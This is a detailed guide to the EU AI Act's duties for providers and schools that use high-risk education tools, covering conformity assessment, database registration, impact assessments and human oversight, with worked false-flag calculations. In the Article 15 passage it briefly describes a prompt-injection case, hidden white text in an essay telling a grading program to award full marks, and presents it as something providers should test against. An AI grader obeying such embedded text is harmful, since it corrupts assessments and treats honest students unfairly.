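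Article 10 requires the data used to train and test a system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. The data must also suit the place and setting in which people will use the system. For QuietHall, that means including video of students with different skin tones, in glasses and headscarves, and in badly lit bedrooms. The company must also look for biases that could lead to discrimination and take measures against them. It could, for instance, compare how often the system flags students with different skin tones, as Yoder-Himes and colleagues did.

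To look for such a bias, the company has to know which students belong to which group, and data about ethnic origin is among the most strictly protected under the GDPR. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added, lets a provider use such data in exceptional cases, if no other data will do. The company may not pass the data on and must delete it after correcting the bias. Deployers may now use such data under the same conditions, so a university could run its own check on QuietHall.

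The data rules are hard to apply to a program built on another company's language model. If a system doesn't involve training AI models, the rules cover only its test data. A company that builds an essay grader on a purchased model would like to rely on this exception because it can't inspect the model's training data, but it is unclear whether training by another company counts as training under this rule.

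### Logs, instructions and human oversight

A high-risk system must automatically record events while it runs. The Act lists the minimum contents of these logs only for certain biometric systems, so the provider of an education tool must decide which events are relevant. For QuietHall, a useful log would show when the program flagged a student, which version was running and what the invigilator did next. The provider must keep any logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. A student's appeal can take longer than six months, so a university should agree a retention period that covers its appeal deadlines.

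The instructions for use are the most important document for a school, because Article 13 requires the provider to supply them with the system. They must cover, among other things:

- the system's intended purpose and how accurate it is;
- known circumstances that may reduce its accuracy or create risks;
- where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people;
- changes that the provider has already planned and assessed;
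- how people should oversee the system, and how to collect and read its logs.

The Act sets no minimum accuracy. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level, which the provider must declare in the instructions, but the provider chooses how to measure it. A single percentage can mislead. Suppose 1,000 students sit an exam under QuietHall and 20 of them cheat. If the program flags 80% of the cheaters and wrongly flags 5% of the honest students, it flags 16 cheaters and 49 honest students. About three quarters of the flagged students are innocent, yet the program has judged about 95% of students correctly. A university should ask what share of honest students the program flags, and how that share varies between groups.

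Article 15 also requires protection against people who try to manipulate the system. A student might hide a line of white text in an essay that tells the grading program to award full marks. The provider should test for this, since the Act mentions inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The design should also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. QuietHall could do this by playing the video clip to the invigilator before it shows any score. The provider can build oversight measures into the program or describe measures for the university to take, and the university has separate duties of its own.

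### Quality management and the self-run assessment

Article 17 also requires the provider, as an organisation, to have written procedures for 13 matters, including design, testing, data, modifications, serious incidents and the responsibilities of managers and staff. Another of the 13 is post-market monitoring, which means collecting and reviewing experience once customers are using the system. The EU dropped the idea of a compulsory template for the monitoring plan and asked the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary one by 2 September 2027, three months before the education duties begin. The Omnibus also extended simplified quality management from the very smallest companies to all small and medium-sized ones.

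The provider then carries out the conformity assessment. For education tools it does so alone, as the European Commission's *Article 43* page shows. Annex VI has three steps:

1. Check that the quality management system meets Article 17.
2. Use the technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the requirements of Articles 8 to 15.
3. Check that the design process and the post-market monitoring match the documentation.

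Some other products, including certain biometric systems, need a certificate from a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has approved to assess products. This would probably apply to any version of QuietHall that inferred an intention to cheat from students' faces. The company could then assess the product alone only if it had fully applied recognised technical standards or the Commission's own specifications.

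One practical argument for self-assessment is that member states have been slow to set up systems for outside assessments, and a compulsory audit of every grading tool could have kept many of them off the market. But self-assessment lets the company that sells the product choose the test, the threshold and the acceptable risk. A company that tests its own product has little reason to ask students to cheat, as the Twente researchers did when they tested Proctorio. The Commission can require outside assessment for education tools through a delegated act, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

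After the assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, in which it takes sole responsibility for the system. If the system processes personal data, the declaration must state that the system complies with data protection law, although this doesn't make every use by a school lawful. The provider keeps the declaration and the technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years.

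It then adds the CE marking, which is also used on toys and phone chargers. For software the marking can be digital, as long as users can easily reach it through the interface or a machine-readable code. The marking on a typical education tool means the company has checked its own product. If a notified body had taken part, its identification number would follow the letters CE.

### The state of the technical standards

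Words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently representative" give a provider little to measure against, and technical standards should supply the detail. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if the standard reflects the law accurately, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a listed standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities start by assuming that the provider meets the requirements the standard covers.

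The standards are late, which was one of the main reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced a temporary measure to skip the final vote on a draft if national members respond positively to the public enquiry. They deal with any comments in the next version. This saves time, but the first edition of a standard may contain problems that commenters have already pointed out.

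The standard on quality management, EN 18286, was adopted on 12 July 2026 and took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, still lists the standards on risk management (prEN 18228) and trustworthiness (prEN 18229-1) as under development.

It is unclear whether EN 18286 already gives the presumption of conformity. Digital Policy Alert calls it a harmonised standard, but the catalogue entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), which dates from shortly before publication, marks it as "Not Harmonized" under the Act. A provider should check that the Official Journal lists the standard before relying on it.

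Providers of education tools don't have to apply the standards, and they can run the assessment themselves either way, but a provider that doesn't use the standards has to describe its own solutions in detail in the technical documentation. EN 18286 covers how a company organises its work, not how often a proctoring program accuses the wrong student, so a school shouldn't be too impressed by a supplier that advertises it.

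### What to ask for before buying

A school has no general right to read the technical documentation, which the provider prepares for the authorities. But the school can get much of what it needs from other documents and ask for the rest in the contract.

| Paper | What to check | How to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use | Intended purpose, error rates, results for particular groups, oversight measures | The provider must supply them |
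| EU declaration of conformity | Exact product name, date, signature | Importers and resellers must check that it comes with the system |
| CE marking | Whether it is easy to find in the program | The provider must add it |
| Planned changes | Whether they include the changes the school wants to make | In the instructions, if there are any |
| Test results by group | False flags or marking errors for students like the school's own | Ask for them in the contract |
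| Summary of the risk assessment | Foreseeable misuse and remaining risks | Ask for it in the contract |
| Log retention period | Whether it covers the school's appeal deadlines | Agree it in the contract |
| Link to the database entry | Whether the stated purpose matches the sales pitch | Ask the supplier |

If the supplier says a tool is exempt, the key document is the written assessment under Article 6(4). The school should also ask about accessibility, because high-risk systems must comply with EU accessibility law, and a proctoring program that doesn't work with a screen reader can prevent a blind student from taking the exam.

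Few suppliers will have all these documents yet, since the duties for education tools start only in December 2027. A school that signs a three-year contract now can ask the supplier to deliver them by a fixed date, with a right to end the contract if the supplier misses the date.

### Who registers and what the public can see

The provider makes the entry before placing the system on the market or putting it into service, according to the European Commission's *Article 49* page. This applies to high-risk education tools under Article 49(1) and to exempt ones under Article 49(2). A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before selling a high-risk system there, and the representative can make the entry. Public authorities register their own use separately, under Article 49(3).

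The database will be open to everyone. According to the European Commission's *Article 71* page, it must be easy to navigate and machine-readable, so a journalist or researcher could download every education entry and compare them. Some police and migration systems are listed in a closed section, and critical infrastructure systems are registered nationally, but neither exception covers education.

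Only the Commission and market surveillance authorities can see database entries for tests in real-world conditions, unless the provider agrees to publish them. A university that helps test an unfinished exam tool on real students may therefore not find the test in the public part of the database.

Providers of high-risk tools fill in Section A of Annex VIII, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Annex VIII* page. The entry for QuietHall could look like this:

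| Field in Section A | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Provider's name, address and contact details | QuietHall Inc., Toronto, Canada, with address, telephone and e-mail |
| 2. Anyone submitting the information for the provider | The authorised representative named in field 3 |
| 3. Authorised representative | QuietHall Representation Ltd, Dublin, Ireland, with contact details |
| 4. Trade name and other identification | QuietHall Online, version 4 |
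| 5. Intended purpose, and the components and functions supported | Monitors students during supervised online university exams and flags possible use of forbidden materials or help from another person. An invigilator reviews every flag. Supports webcam analysis, screen analysis and incident reports. |
| 6. Information used and operating logic | Uses webcam video and screen activity. A trained model detects faces, phones and papers. The program flags a student when a phone or second face stays visible for more than three seconds, or when the student opens a forbidden program. |
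| 7. Status | On the market |
| 8. Notified body's certificate | Not applicable |
| 9. Scanned copy of the certificate | Not applicable |
| 10. Member states where the system is available | Ireland, the Netherlands, Sweden |
| 11. EU declaration of conformity | Copy attached |
| 12. Electronic instructions for use | Attached |
| 13. Link to further information (optional) | Link to the product page |

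Field 12 may prove the most useful. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, so a flagged student could look up how often QuietHall makes mistakes, if the provider has chosen an informative measure. The provider must keep the entry up to date, so field 7 should also show any recall of the product.

However, Section A has no field for the number of students affected or for complaints, and the test reports stay in the technical documentation rather than the entry.

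### The entry for an exempt tool

AdmitSort, the exempt file organiser, needs a much shorter entry, with only the seven fields now in Section B. The numbering of those fields has gaps because lawmakers deleted two others.

| Field in Section B | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Provider's name, address and contact details | AdmitSort GmbH, Leipzig, Germany, with address, telephone and e-mail |
| 2. Anyone submitting the information for the provider | Not applicable |
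| 3. Authorised representative | Not applicable |
| 4. Trade name and other identification | AdmitSort, version 2 |
| 5. Intended purpose | Organises university applications before staff assess them. Files them by programme and level, copies grades into a table, and flags duplicates and missing documents. Does not score, rank or filter applicants. |
| 6. Condition or conditions under Article 6(3) | Article 6(3)(a), narrow procedural task, and Article 6(3)(d), preparatory task |
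| 8. Status | On the market |

The entry lists the conditions the provider relies on, but the reader has to judge from field 5 whether the system meets them. No field covers profiling, although a system that profiles people can't use the exemption. A provider doesn't have to include the last sentence of the sample purpose, but a university should be wary of a purpose vague enough to include scoring.

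### The dispute over exempt tools

Exempt tools nearly disappeared from the database after the Commission proposed in November 2025, as part of the Omnibus, to end their registration. The AI Act Service Desk said the aim was to reduce the burden on systems that are used in high-risk areas but perform tasks that aren't high-risk. The Commission had consulted businesses on problems with the Act, including through a panel of small and medium-sized companies. The proposal had some logic, since it seems odd to list a tool that poses no significant risk in a register of risky systems, and the provider would still have had to write an assessment that authorities could request.

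Industry largely welcomed the idea, while civil society groups and some legislators warned that it could become an enforcement loophole, according to *A view from Brussels*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). An authority can ask for an assessment only if it knows the product exists. Without registration, a company that wrongly declared its admissions software exempt would have held the only record of that decision.

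The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor also wanted to keep registration. In a joint opinion of 20 January 2026, they argued that ending it would reduce accountability and encourage providers to claim the exemption without good reason. The Council, which represents national governments, wanted companies to register even if they believed their system didn't belong in the database, according to heise online's *Omnibus AI Act*.

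The deal keeps registration, as the critics wanted, but shortens the form as a concession to the Commission. Travers Smith's *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines*, a law firm's summary of the deal, describes this as a reversal of earlier drafts, with reduced information requirements. Recital 22 of the Omnibus calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but adds that the requirements should be simpler and more proportionate.

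Lawmakers therefore deleted points 7 and 9 of Section B. In the 2024 text, point 7 required a short summary of the grounds on which the provider considered the system not to be high-risk. Point 9 required a list of the member states where the system was available. AdmitSort's provider would have had to add something like this:

- *Point 7.* AdmitSort only files, copies and compares documents before staff begin their assessment. It does not evaluate applicants or predict their behaviour.
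- *Point 9.* Germany, Austria, Ireland.

Deleting point 7 saves providers very little work, because they must write down their reasons anyway and could have copied two sentences into the form. The public loses the most informative part of the entry. A rival company, a student union or a journalist could have compared the stated grounds with what the product does and reported a weak claim to the authorities. They can still compare the product with the intended purpose in field 5, but that field does not include the provider's reasons for thinking the exemption applies.

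The deletion of point 9 matters more to the authorities, because an official in Vienna who wants to check exempt school software can no longer use the entry to see which products are on sale in Austria. The amendment also left a reference to the deleted point in Article 49(4), on police and migration systems.

### Whether the database is open

The database isn't open yet. The Commission plans to launch it in the second half of 2027, according to the news site Euractiv (Henning, 2026, *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*). But the Omnibus did not postpone Article 49 itself.

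The European Commission has a trial site called the *High-Risk AI Systems Database*, labelled "POC", presumably for "proof of concept". The welcome text describes it as the official database, with a comprehensive view of AI systems in use across the EU. Even the finished database won't be that comprehensive, because most AI systems don't have to be registered, and an ordinary private school doesn't have to register its use of a high-risk one.

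A school can't yet follow the Commission's advice to check the database to see whether a supplier has used the exemption. It has to ask the supplier directly, and can use the fields of Annex VIII as a questionnaire. If the supplier says its tool is exempt, the school should also ask for the information that the deleted point 7 covered.

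## Before first use: impact assessment and registration by public schools

From 2 December 2027, a public school or university must assess how its use of a high-risk tool could affect people's fundamental rights and send the results to the market surveillance authority, even if the supplier has already registered the tool. It will usually also need a separate assessment under data protection law, which already applies. It must then register its use in the EU database, including summaries of both assessments.

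The school should look up the supplier's entry in the EU database before starting its impact assessment or registration. A public authority may not use a high-risk system that it finds missing from the database, so without an entry that work would be wasted.

### Who must assess the impact on fundamental rights

Article 27, in the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, applies to deployers that are either "bodies governed by public law" or private entities that provide public services. It covers all four education uses but not exempt tools.

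The supplier has already assessed risks, but only for the product in general. It doesn't know whether a particular university reviews the recording before accusing a student, or how long an appeal takes. Article 27 requires the deployer to examine these local facts and their effect on rights such as education, non-discrimination and data protection.

The impact assessment duty can also apply to private schools. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page lists education among the fields where private entities provide services linked to public-interest tasks. The recital does not specify whether every paid course is such a service.

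### The six elements

The assessment must contain:

- (a) a description of the processes in which the deployer will use the system;
- (b) the period and frequency of use;
- (c) the categories of people and groups that the use is likely to affect;
- (d) the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account the provider's instructions;
- (e) a description of how people will oversee the system;
- (f) what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints.

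Four of these are descriptions an exam office could write in a day. Element (d) is harder because the school must use the supplier's error rates to estimate how many of its own students the tool will harm.

### A worked example of false flags

Suppose a public university wants to use QuietHall, the fictional exam-monitoring program from the previous section, for 8,000 exam sittings a year. All figures in this example are invented. Students cheat in 2% of the sittings. The program flags 90% of those sittings and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

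| | Sittings | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student cheats | 160 | 144 | 16 |
| Student is honest | 7,840 | 392 | 7,448 |
| Total | 8,000 | 536 | 7,464 |

Of the 536 flags, 392 are wrong, which is 73%. This happens because there are 49 honest sittings for every dishonest one, so a small error rate among honest students produces more flags than a high detection rate among cheats. If *c* is the share of sittings with cheating, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-flag rate, the share of wrong flags is

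*f*(1 − *c*) / [*f*(1 − *c*) + *dc*] = 0.049 / (0.049 + 0.018) = 0.73.

Better detection would barely help, since 71% of flags would still be wrong even if the program caught every cheat. Most flags would be right only if the false-flag rate fell below about 1.8%. The result also depends on how much cheating there is. If students cheated in 10% of sittings, a third of the flags would be wrong, and if they cheated in 0.5%, about 92% would be. No university knows the exact rate, so the university should repeat the calculation with several guesses. A detection rate of 90% is also generous, given that Proctorio flagged none of the six cheaters in the Twente experiment.

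These numbers affect nearly every part of the assessment, including element (b), the frequency of use. If errors are random, an honest student who sits 20 monitored exams during a degree has a 64% chance of at least one wrong flag. The errors probably aren't random, since the program may keep flagging the same few students, and a record of repeated flags looks like evidence of guilt.

Under element (c), the university has to consider which groups the errors affect. Suppose 1,000 of the honest sittings belong to students with disabilities, and the program wrongly flags 10% of them. Those students would receive 100 of the 392 wrong flags, about a quarter, although they account for only an eighth of the honest sittings. The overall error rate of 5% would not show this, so the university should include the error rate for students with disabilities in the assessment.

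For element (e), "an invigilator reviews every flag" is too brief a description. At 15 minutes per recording, 536 flags take 134 hours to review, so the university has to say who will do the work and when. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they upheld one in ten of the wrong flags and nine in ten of the right ones, about 39 honest students and 130 cheats would face proceedings. Review would cut the share of innocent students from 73% of those flagged to 23% of those facing proceedings, which is still nearly one in four.

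The measures under element (f) should follow from that. The university could rule out any penalty based on a flag alone, let the student see the recording, and have someone other than the original reviewer hear appeals. It could also decide in advance when to stop using the system, for example if reviewers dismiss more than 80% of the flags in an exam period.

Article 27 sets no limit on acceptable risk. Read on its own, it would let a university report that 73% of its flags will be wrong and still use the system. But the report would show that the university knew the error rate, which could be very useful to a student in an appeal.

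### Notifying the authority

After the assessment, the school must notify the market surveillance authority of the results and submit the completed official template. The school doesn't need the authority's approval, and Article 27 sets no waiting period before first use.

The official template for the fundamental rights impact assessment is still a draft. The Commission's AI Office wrote it with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* (16 November 2026). Feedback is open until 15 January 2027. The Commission also invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to try the draft on one of their own systems. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it, and the Commission plans to offer it as an online tool.

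A school can safely start now, because the draft follows the six elements of Article 27. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by the civil society organisation ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, divides the work into five phases and includes a questionnaire. It is written mainly for public authorities. Catalonia's data protection authority has released a free desktop program that rates each affected right on four risk levels (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). Either can help a school think through the risks, but it will still have to copy its answers into the official template.

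Such tools matter because the law requires little procedure. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises the article's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards, and calls for active participation in the assessments. The criticism is fair for schools. Article 27 lets a university complete the assessment without speaking to any students, who could probably tell it more about element (d) than the supplier could. A university could easily consult them anyway by meeting with the student union and the disability office.

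### Reusing an earlier assessment

The duty applies to the first use of a system. In similar cases, the deployer may rely on an earlier fundamental rights impact assessment or an existing impact assessment by the provider. If the university's law faculty has already assessed QuietHall for written online exams, the medical faculty can probably reuse most of the work for its own written exams. The case for reuse is weaker for an oral exam, where the program would analyse a conversation.

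Article 27 doesn't specify who must have carried out the earlier assessment a school relies on. A ministry could therefore let one school assess a grading platform and have the others build on the result, which would spare small schools a task they are poorly equipped for. Each school would still need to check the parts that depend on local conditions, above all its pupils, staff and complaints procedure. A school where a third of the pupils are still learning the language of instruction can't adopt the assessment of a school that has hardly any.

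Relying only on the provider's assessment is riskier because the provider has an interest in a reassuring conclusion and can't describe the school's oversight or complaints procedure, which elements (e) and (f) require.

The deployer must also update the information when any of the six elements changes or goes out of date. If the university monitors 20,000 sittings instead of the planned 8,000, or halves the number of reviewers, its assessment is out of date.

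### The data protection impact assessment

The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment when processing personal data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process the data, must carry it out. For these tools, the controller is normally the school. The assessment describes the processing, examines whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and the measures to address them. This duty has applied since 2018, so a university that monitors exams through webcams today can't wait until December 2027 to do its assessment.

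All four high-risk uses in education involve judging individuals, so a school that must do the Article 27 assessment will nearly always need a data protection impact assessment too. The reverse isn't true, as the IAPP also notes. A homework plagiarism checker or an adaptive tutor may fall outside the high-risk class, on the Commission's reading, and still need one.

The two overlap a good deal, but each covers ground that the other leaves out:

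| | Fundamental rights impact assessment | Data protection impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Act, Article 27 | GDPR, Article 35 |
| When | Before first use of a high-risk system | Before processing likely to create a high risk |
| Main subject | Harm to people from this particular use | Risks from processing personal data |
| Must the school justify the use as necessary? | Not expressly | Yes |
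| Views of those affected | No express duty to ask | Ask where appropriate |
| Contact with an authority | Notify the market surveillance authority of the results | Consult the data protection authority if a high risk remains despite the measures |

The GDPR assessment is the stricter of the two in practice because it requires the university to show that the processing is necessary. In the example, the university would have to explain why it needs to film students in their bedrooms when it could hold the exam in a hall with invigilators. This might be easier to justify for distance learners than for students who live on campus. If the university can't reduce the risk to an acceptable level, it must consult the data protection authority before it starts.

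The Omnibus made it easier to combine the two documents. The 2024 text said only that the fundamental rights assessment should complement the data protection one. Under the amended Article 27, a deployer that has already met one of the obligations in its data protection assessment may refer to the relevant section or copy it across. For instance, the university can write one description of what QuietHall records and who can see it, and use it in both assessments.

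The IAPP reports that planned joint guidelines could allow operators to cover both assessments in a single document, while recognising that the data protection assessment is broader and the fundamental rights assessment concerns a specific use. The European Data Protection Board published a draft template for the data protection assessment in April 2026 (Liebermann, 2026, *EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public consultation*), so schools now have two draft forms from different bodies.

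DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, from Catalonia, shows what a single document combining both assessments might look like. The 64-page template starts with a description of the project and the AI system, followed by a section for determining which assessments are necessary. It has separate parts on children's data and the opinions of the people concerned. A primary school with a part-time secretary won't fill in 64 pages for each tool, which is another reason for ministries and municipalities to prepare shared assessments.

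### Registering the school's own use

Public authorities, and those acting on their behalf, must register before they put a high-risk system into service or use it. The procedure under European Commission's text of Article 49(3) is short:

1. Check that the provider's entry exists and matches the product and version the school has bought.
2. Register the school, or the authority that runs it, as a deployer.
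3. Select the system.
4. Register its use by filling in the five fields of Annex VIII, Section C.

The example university has 2,000 students who each take four exams, which makes 8,000 sittings. Its entry could look like this. The field names follow the European Commission's text of the annex, and the answers are invented.

| Field in Section C | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Deployer's name, address and contact details | The university, with address, telephone and e-mail |
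| 2. Person submitting the information for the deployer | Head of the examinations office, with contact details |
| 3. Link to the provider's entry | Link to the entry for QuietHall Online, version 4 |
| 4. Summary of the fundamental rights impact assessment | We will monitor about 8,000 online exam sittings a year. We expect about 540 flags, of which about 390 will concern honest students. Students with disabilities may receive a disproportionate share. Two trained staff members review every flag, a flag alone never leads to a penalty, and students can see the recording and appeal. |
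| 5. Summary of the data protection impact assessment | The program records webcam video and screen activity. Only examinations staff can view recordings, and we delete them after the appeal deadline. Students may sit the exam in a supervised room on campus instead. |

Fields 4 and 5 are the ones a student would want to read. The annex doesn't say how long or specific the summaries must be, so a university could write that it "identified risks and adopted appropriate measures" without naming any of them. The official template may encourage better summaries, but until the Commission or an authority sets a standard, their quality will depend on the school.

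The GDPR does not require anyone to publish a data protection impact assessment, so field 5 makes public information that schools could previously keep private. The field applies only "where applicable", meaning where the school had to make that assessment. Everyone will be able to read the entry, so a school should leave out security details, such as where it stores recordings. The name in field 2 will also be public. Under the European Commission's text of Article 71, the database must include the names and contact details of the people who are responsible for registering and have legal authority to represent the deployer. The school should tell those employees beforehand, and use an office telephone number and e-mail address.

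A university must keep its entry up to date. If it stops using QuietHall, or updates its assessment after a bad exam period, it has to change the entry.

A public university that builds its own high-risk AI grading system has to register twice. It makes the full provider's entry under Section A, then registers its own use of the system as a public authority under Section C, with a link to the first entry.

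### When the system is not in the database

Article 26(8) forbids a public authority to use a high-risk system that it finds unregistered, even if an exam is imminent, and requires it to inform the provider or distributor. A university should therefore check the entry before it signs the contract and again before the first exam, and the contract should let it withhold payment if the entry is missing. Asking the supplier whether it has registered isn't enough, because field 3 requires a link to the entry.

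Under the rule, a public school should not let its teachers mark with a general chatbot that isn't registered as a high-risk system, unless the school is prepared to take on the provider's duties itself. Schools can easily check whether a chatbot is registered, while it can be difficult to tell whether the company intended it for marking.

A supplier may have registered a tool as exempt when the school thinks it is high-risk. Suppose AdmitSort, the file organiser, starts predicting who will enrol and so loses the exemption, but its old entry under Section B is still in the database. It makes little sense to treat that entry as lifting the ban, even though the system literally "has been registered", because a company could then satisfy the rule with the wrong form. The school should tell the supplier and leave the tool switched off until the entry is correct.

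### Who counts as a public authority

Registration binds "public authorities", and the Act doesn't define the term. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the trial site of the database repeats it without explaining it, and adds only that a deployer outside the listed groups has no obligation to register. Article 27 uses different words, so an institution can owe the assessment without owing the registration. For five common kinds of institution, the most likely results are:

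| Institution | Fundamental rights impact assessment | Registration |
|---|---|---|
| State school | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomous public university | Yes | Probably |
| State-funded church school | Yes | Unclear |
| Private university | Probably | No, unless it acts for a public authority |
| Testing company | Depends on the exam | Only when it acts for a public authority |

State schools are the simple case, except for who fills in the forms. In many places the school has no legal personality and the municipality or the state runs it. The municipality may then be the deployer, and could make one assessment for all its schools that use the same tool in the same way. Each head teacher should still know which tools the database lists for the school.

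**An autonomous public university** must almost certainly carry out the assessment. Article 27's phrase "bodies governed by public law" also appears in the EU's 2014 directive on public procurement, where it covers non-commercial bodies with their own legal personality that serve the general interest and depend on the state, for instance because the state provides most of their money or appoints most of their board. The AI Act doesn't refer to this definition, and it can't simply be carried over, because the directive lists state and local authorities separately and Article 27 can hardly have been meant to leave them out. But a mostly state-funded university fits the definition well.

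It is less certain that public universities must register, but they should. Registering unnecessarily requires little beyond publishing two summaries, whereas a university that failed to make a required entry would be in breach for as long as it used the tool. A university could argue that it is independent of the government, and that lawmakers would have repeated the phrase from Article 27 if they had wanted to cover every public-law body. But in many countries a public university exercises official power when it refuses an applicant or withholds a degree, and students can challenge it in an administrative court. Article 71 also describes the deployers who fill in Section C as anyone who is, or acts for, a "public authority, agency or body", which sounds wider than ministries and town halls.

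A state-funded church school must carry out the impact assessment either as a body governed by public law, which it may be if the state pays most of its costs, or as a private entity that provides a public service.

It is hard to say whether a publicly funded private school must register. Public money alone doesn't make a private body a public authority. The Act's definition of law enforcement authorities supports this reading, because it lists public authorities separately from "any other body or entity" that national law entrusts with public powers. Article 49(3) has no such second category, but it does cover "persons acting on their behalf". A church school that awards the state's leaving certificate could be acting on the state's behalf when it grades the exam. This is harder to argue when the same school uses software to choose its pupils. The answer may therefore differ between two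 tools in the same school, and between countries with different school systems. Education ministries know how their national law treats such schools, so they are better placed than head teachers to settle the question.

A private university that awards recognised degrees probably has to carry out the assessment, given what the recital says about education. The case is weaker for a company that sells weekend wine-tasting courses, even if it counts as an educational institution. A private institution in doubt should start with the Commission's draft explanatory notice, which gives guidance on which deployers must carry out the assessment and is still open for comment.

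A private university doesn't have to register unless it acts for a public authority, and the ban on using unregistered systems doesn't apply to it. Students at a public university can therefore look up how many false accusations it expects from its exam software, while students at a private university using the same software can't. The private university can easily fix this by publishing on its website the summaries that public universities must register. It should also check that its supplier has registered, since a provider that skipped registration may have skipped other duties.

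A testing company that only sells software to universities is a provider and doesn't have to do the assessment or the deployer's registration. If it runs its own exams with AI monitoring, it is also a deployer. A language certificate that people need for university admission looks like a public service, but a certificate in using a particular brand of accounting software probably doesn't. The company doesn't have to register its use in either case, as long as it acts on its own account.

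But if a ministry hires the company to run the national school-leaving exam, the company acts on behalf of a public authority, and the use must be registered. Article 26(8) bans only public authorities themselves from using unregistered systems, and doesn't mention those acting for them. This gap should make little difference, since the company can't complete field 3 of the registration without a link to the provider's entry. The ministry can close the gap by writing the ban into the contract, which can also state which of them will make the assessments and register the use.

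## Using a high-risk tool: oversight, notice and explanations

Once a school starts using a high-risk tool, most of its ongoing duties come from Article 26, which Osborne Clarke reproduces as amended. These duties apply equally to private and public schools, except for the registration rules for public authorities.

### Following the instructions and checking the input

The school must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that staff use the tool according to the provider's instructions. Suppose the manual for an essay-marking program limits it to typed answers in French. A teacher who scans in handwritten answers has broken that limit, and the school is responsible even if the marks look sensible. Few teachers will read a long manual, so someone should condense it to one page listing what the program may mark and when a person has to step in.

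The school decides how to organise the oversight that the provider prescribes. If the instructions require a second person to check every failing script, the school chooses who that is.

The school must also ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. For a marking program, the input includes the scanned answers and the marking scheme. If the school's scanner cuts off the last line of every page, students who fill the page will lose marks, and the provider's testing could not have prevented this. The duty doesn't cover a dark picture from a webcam that a student uses at home, because the school doesn't control the webcam, but whoever reviews the recording should still allow for the poor picture.

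The word "representative" makes little sense for a single script, but it matters when the school gives the program sample answers to mark by, as some products allow. If every sample comes from the strongest class, the program may give the wrong mark to a correct but clumsily written answer.

### Choosing and training the people in charge

The school must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. That authority has to exist in practice. A teacher who must justify every changed mark to the head of department, but can accept a suggested mark without comment, will soon stop changing marks. Support mostly means time. Article 26 sets no minimum number of scripts a person must read, so a school could formally comply even if it gave a teacher ten minutes to review a hundred essays.

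Training also falls under Article 4, on AI literacy, which covers every AI system a school uses, not only high-risk ones. The 2024 text required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. Since July 2026 they have only had to take measures to support the development of that literacy, and they need not guarantee any particular level for anyone. According to Recital 8 of the amending regulation, the stricter duty did not suit all organisations and burdened smaller ones in particular. The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply.

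A school can probably satisfy the new Article 4 with a modest programme, such as an introductory course and a person to ask. But the amendment did not change Article 26, so a teacher who oversees a high-risk marking program must still have the necessary competence. The school can't answer a complaint about a badly supervised exam by citing the weaker duty in Article 4.

### How far teachers follow AI marks

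The largest recent experiment on this comes from Greece. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) showed 1,339 serving teachers a piece of student work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were right, so the teachers could work out the fair mark. The suggestion was too harsh for some teachers, whose student had four right answers and deserved 8, and too lenient for the others, whose student had one right answer and deserved 2. The researchers randomly told teachers that either a colleague or an algorithm had suggested the mark, and measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one.

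When the suggestion was too harsh and came from a colleague, the teachers' marks were on average 1.39 points from the fair mark. The AI label widened this gap by 0.30 points (22%) after adjusting for differences between the teachers, but by only 0.20 points (about 14%) without the adjustment. When the suggestion was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. The teachers were therefore less ready to restore marks wrongly withheld by an AI than by a colleague, but equally ready to remove marks wrongly awarded by either.

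The label's effect was small compared with the error that remained without it. Teachers who thought a colleague had set the harsh mark had the right answers in front of them, but their marks still kept nearly half of the three-point error. The experiment had no group who marked without a suggestion, so it can't show how much a suggested mark influences teachers whatever its source. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, the registry entry for a trial scheduled for late 2025, includes such a group and compares it with teachers who see an AI mark and teachers who see an AI mark with a short explanation.

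The label had the clearest effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, though the differences between groups are uncertain. Schools often put these teachers in charge of new software. General scepticism doesn't seem to protect teachers either, since those in the study were, on average, somewhat unwilling to let AI grade at all.

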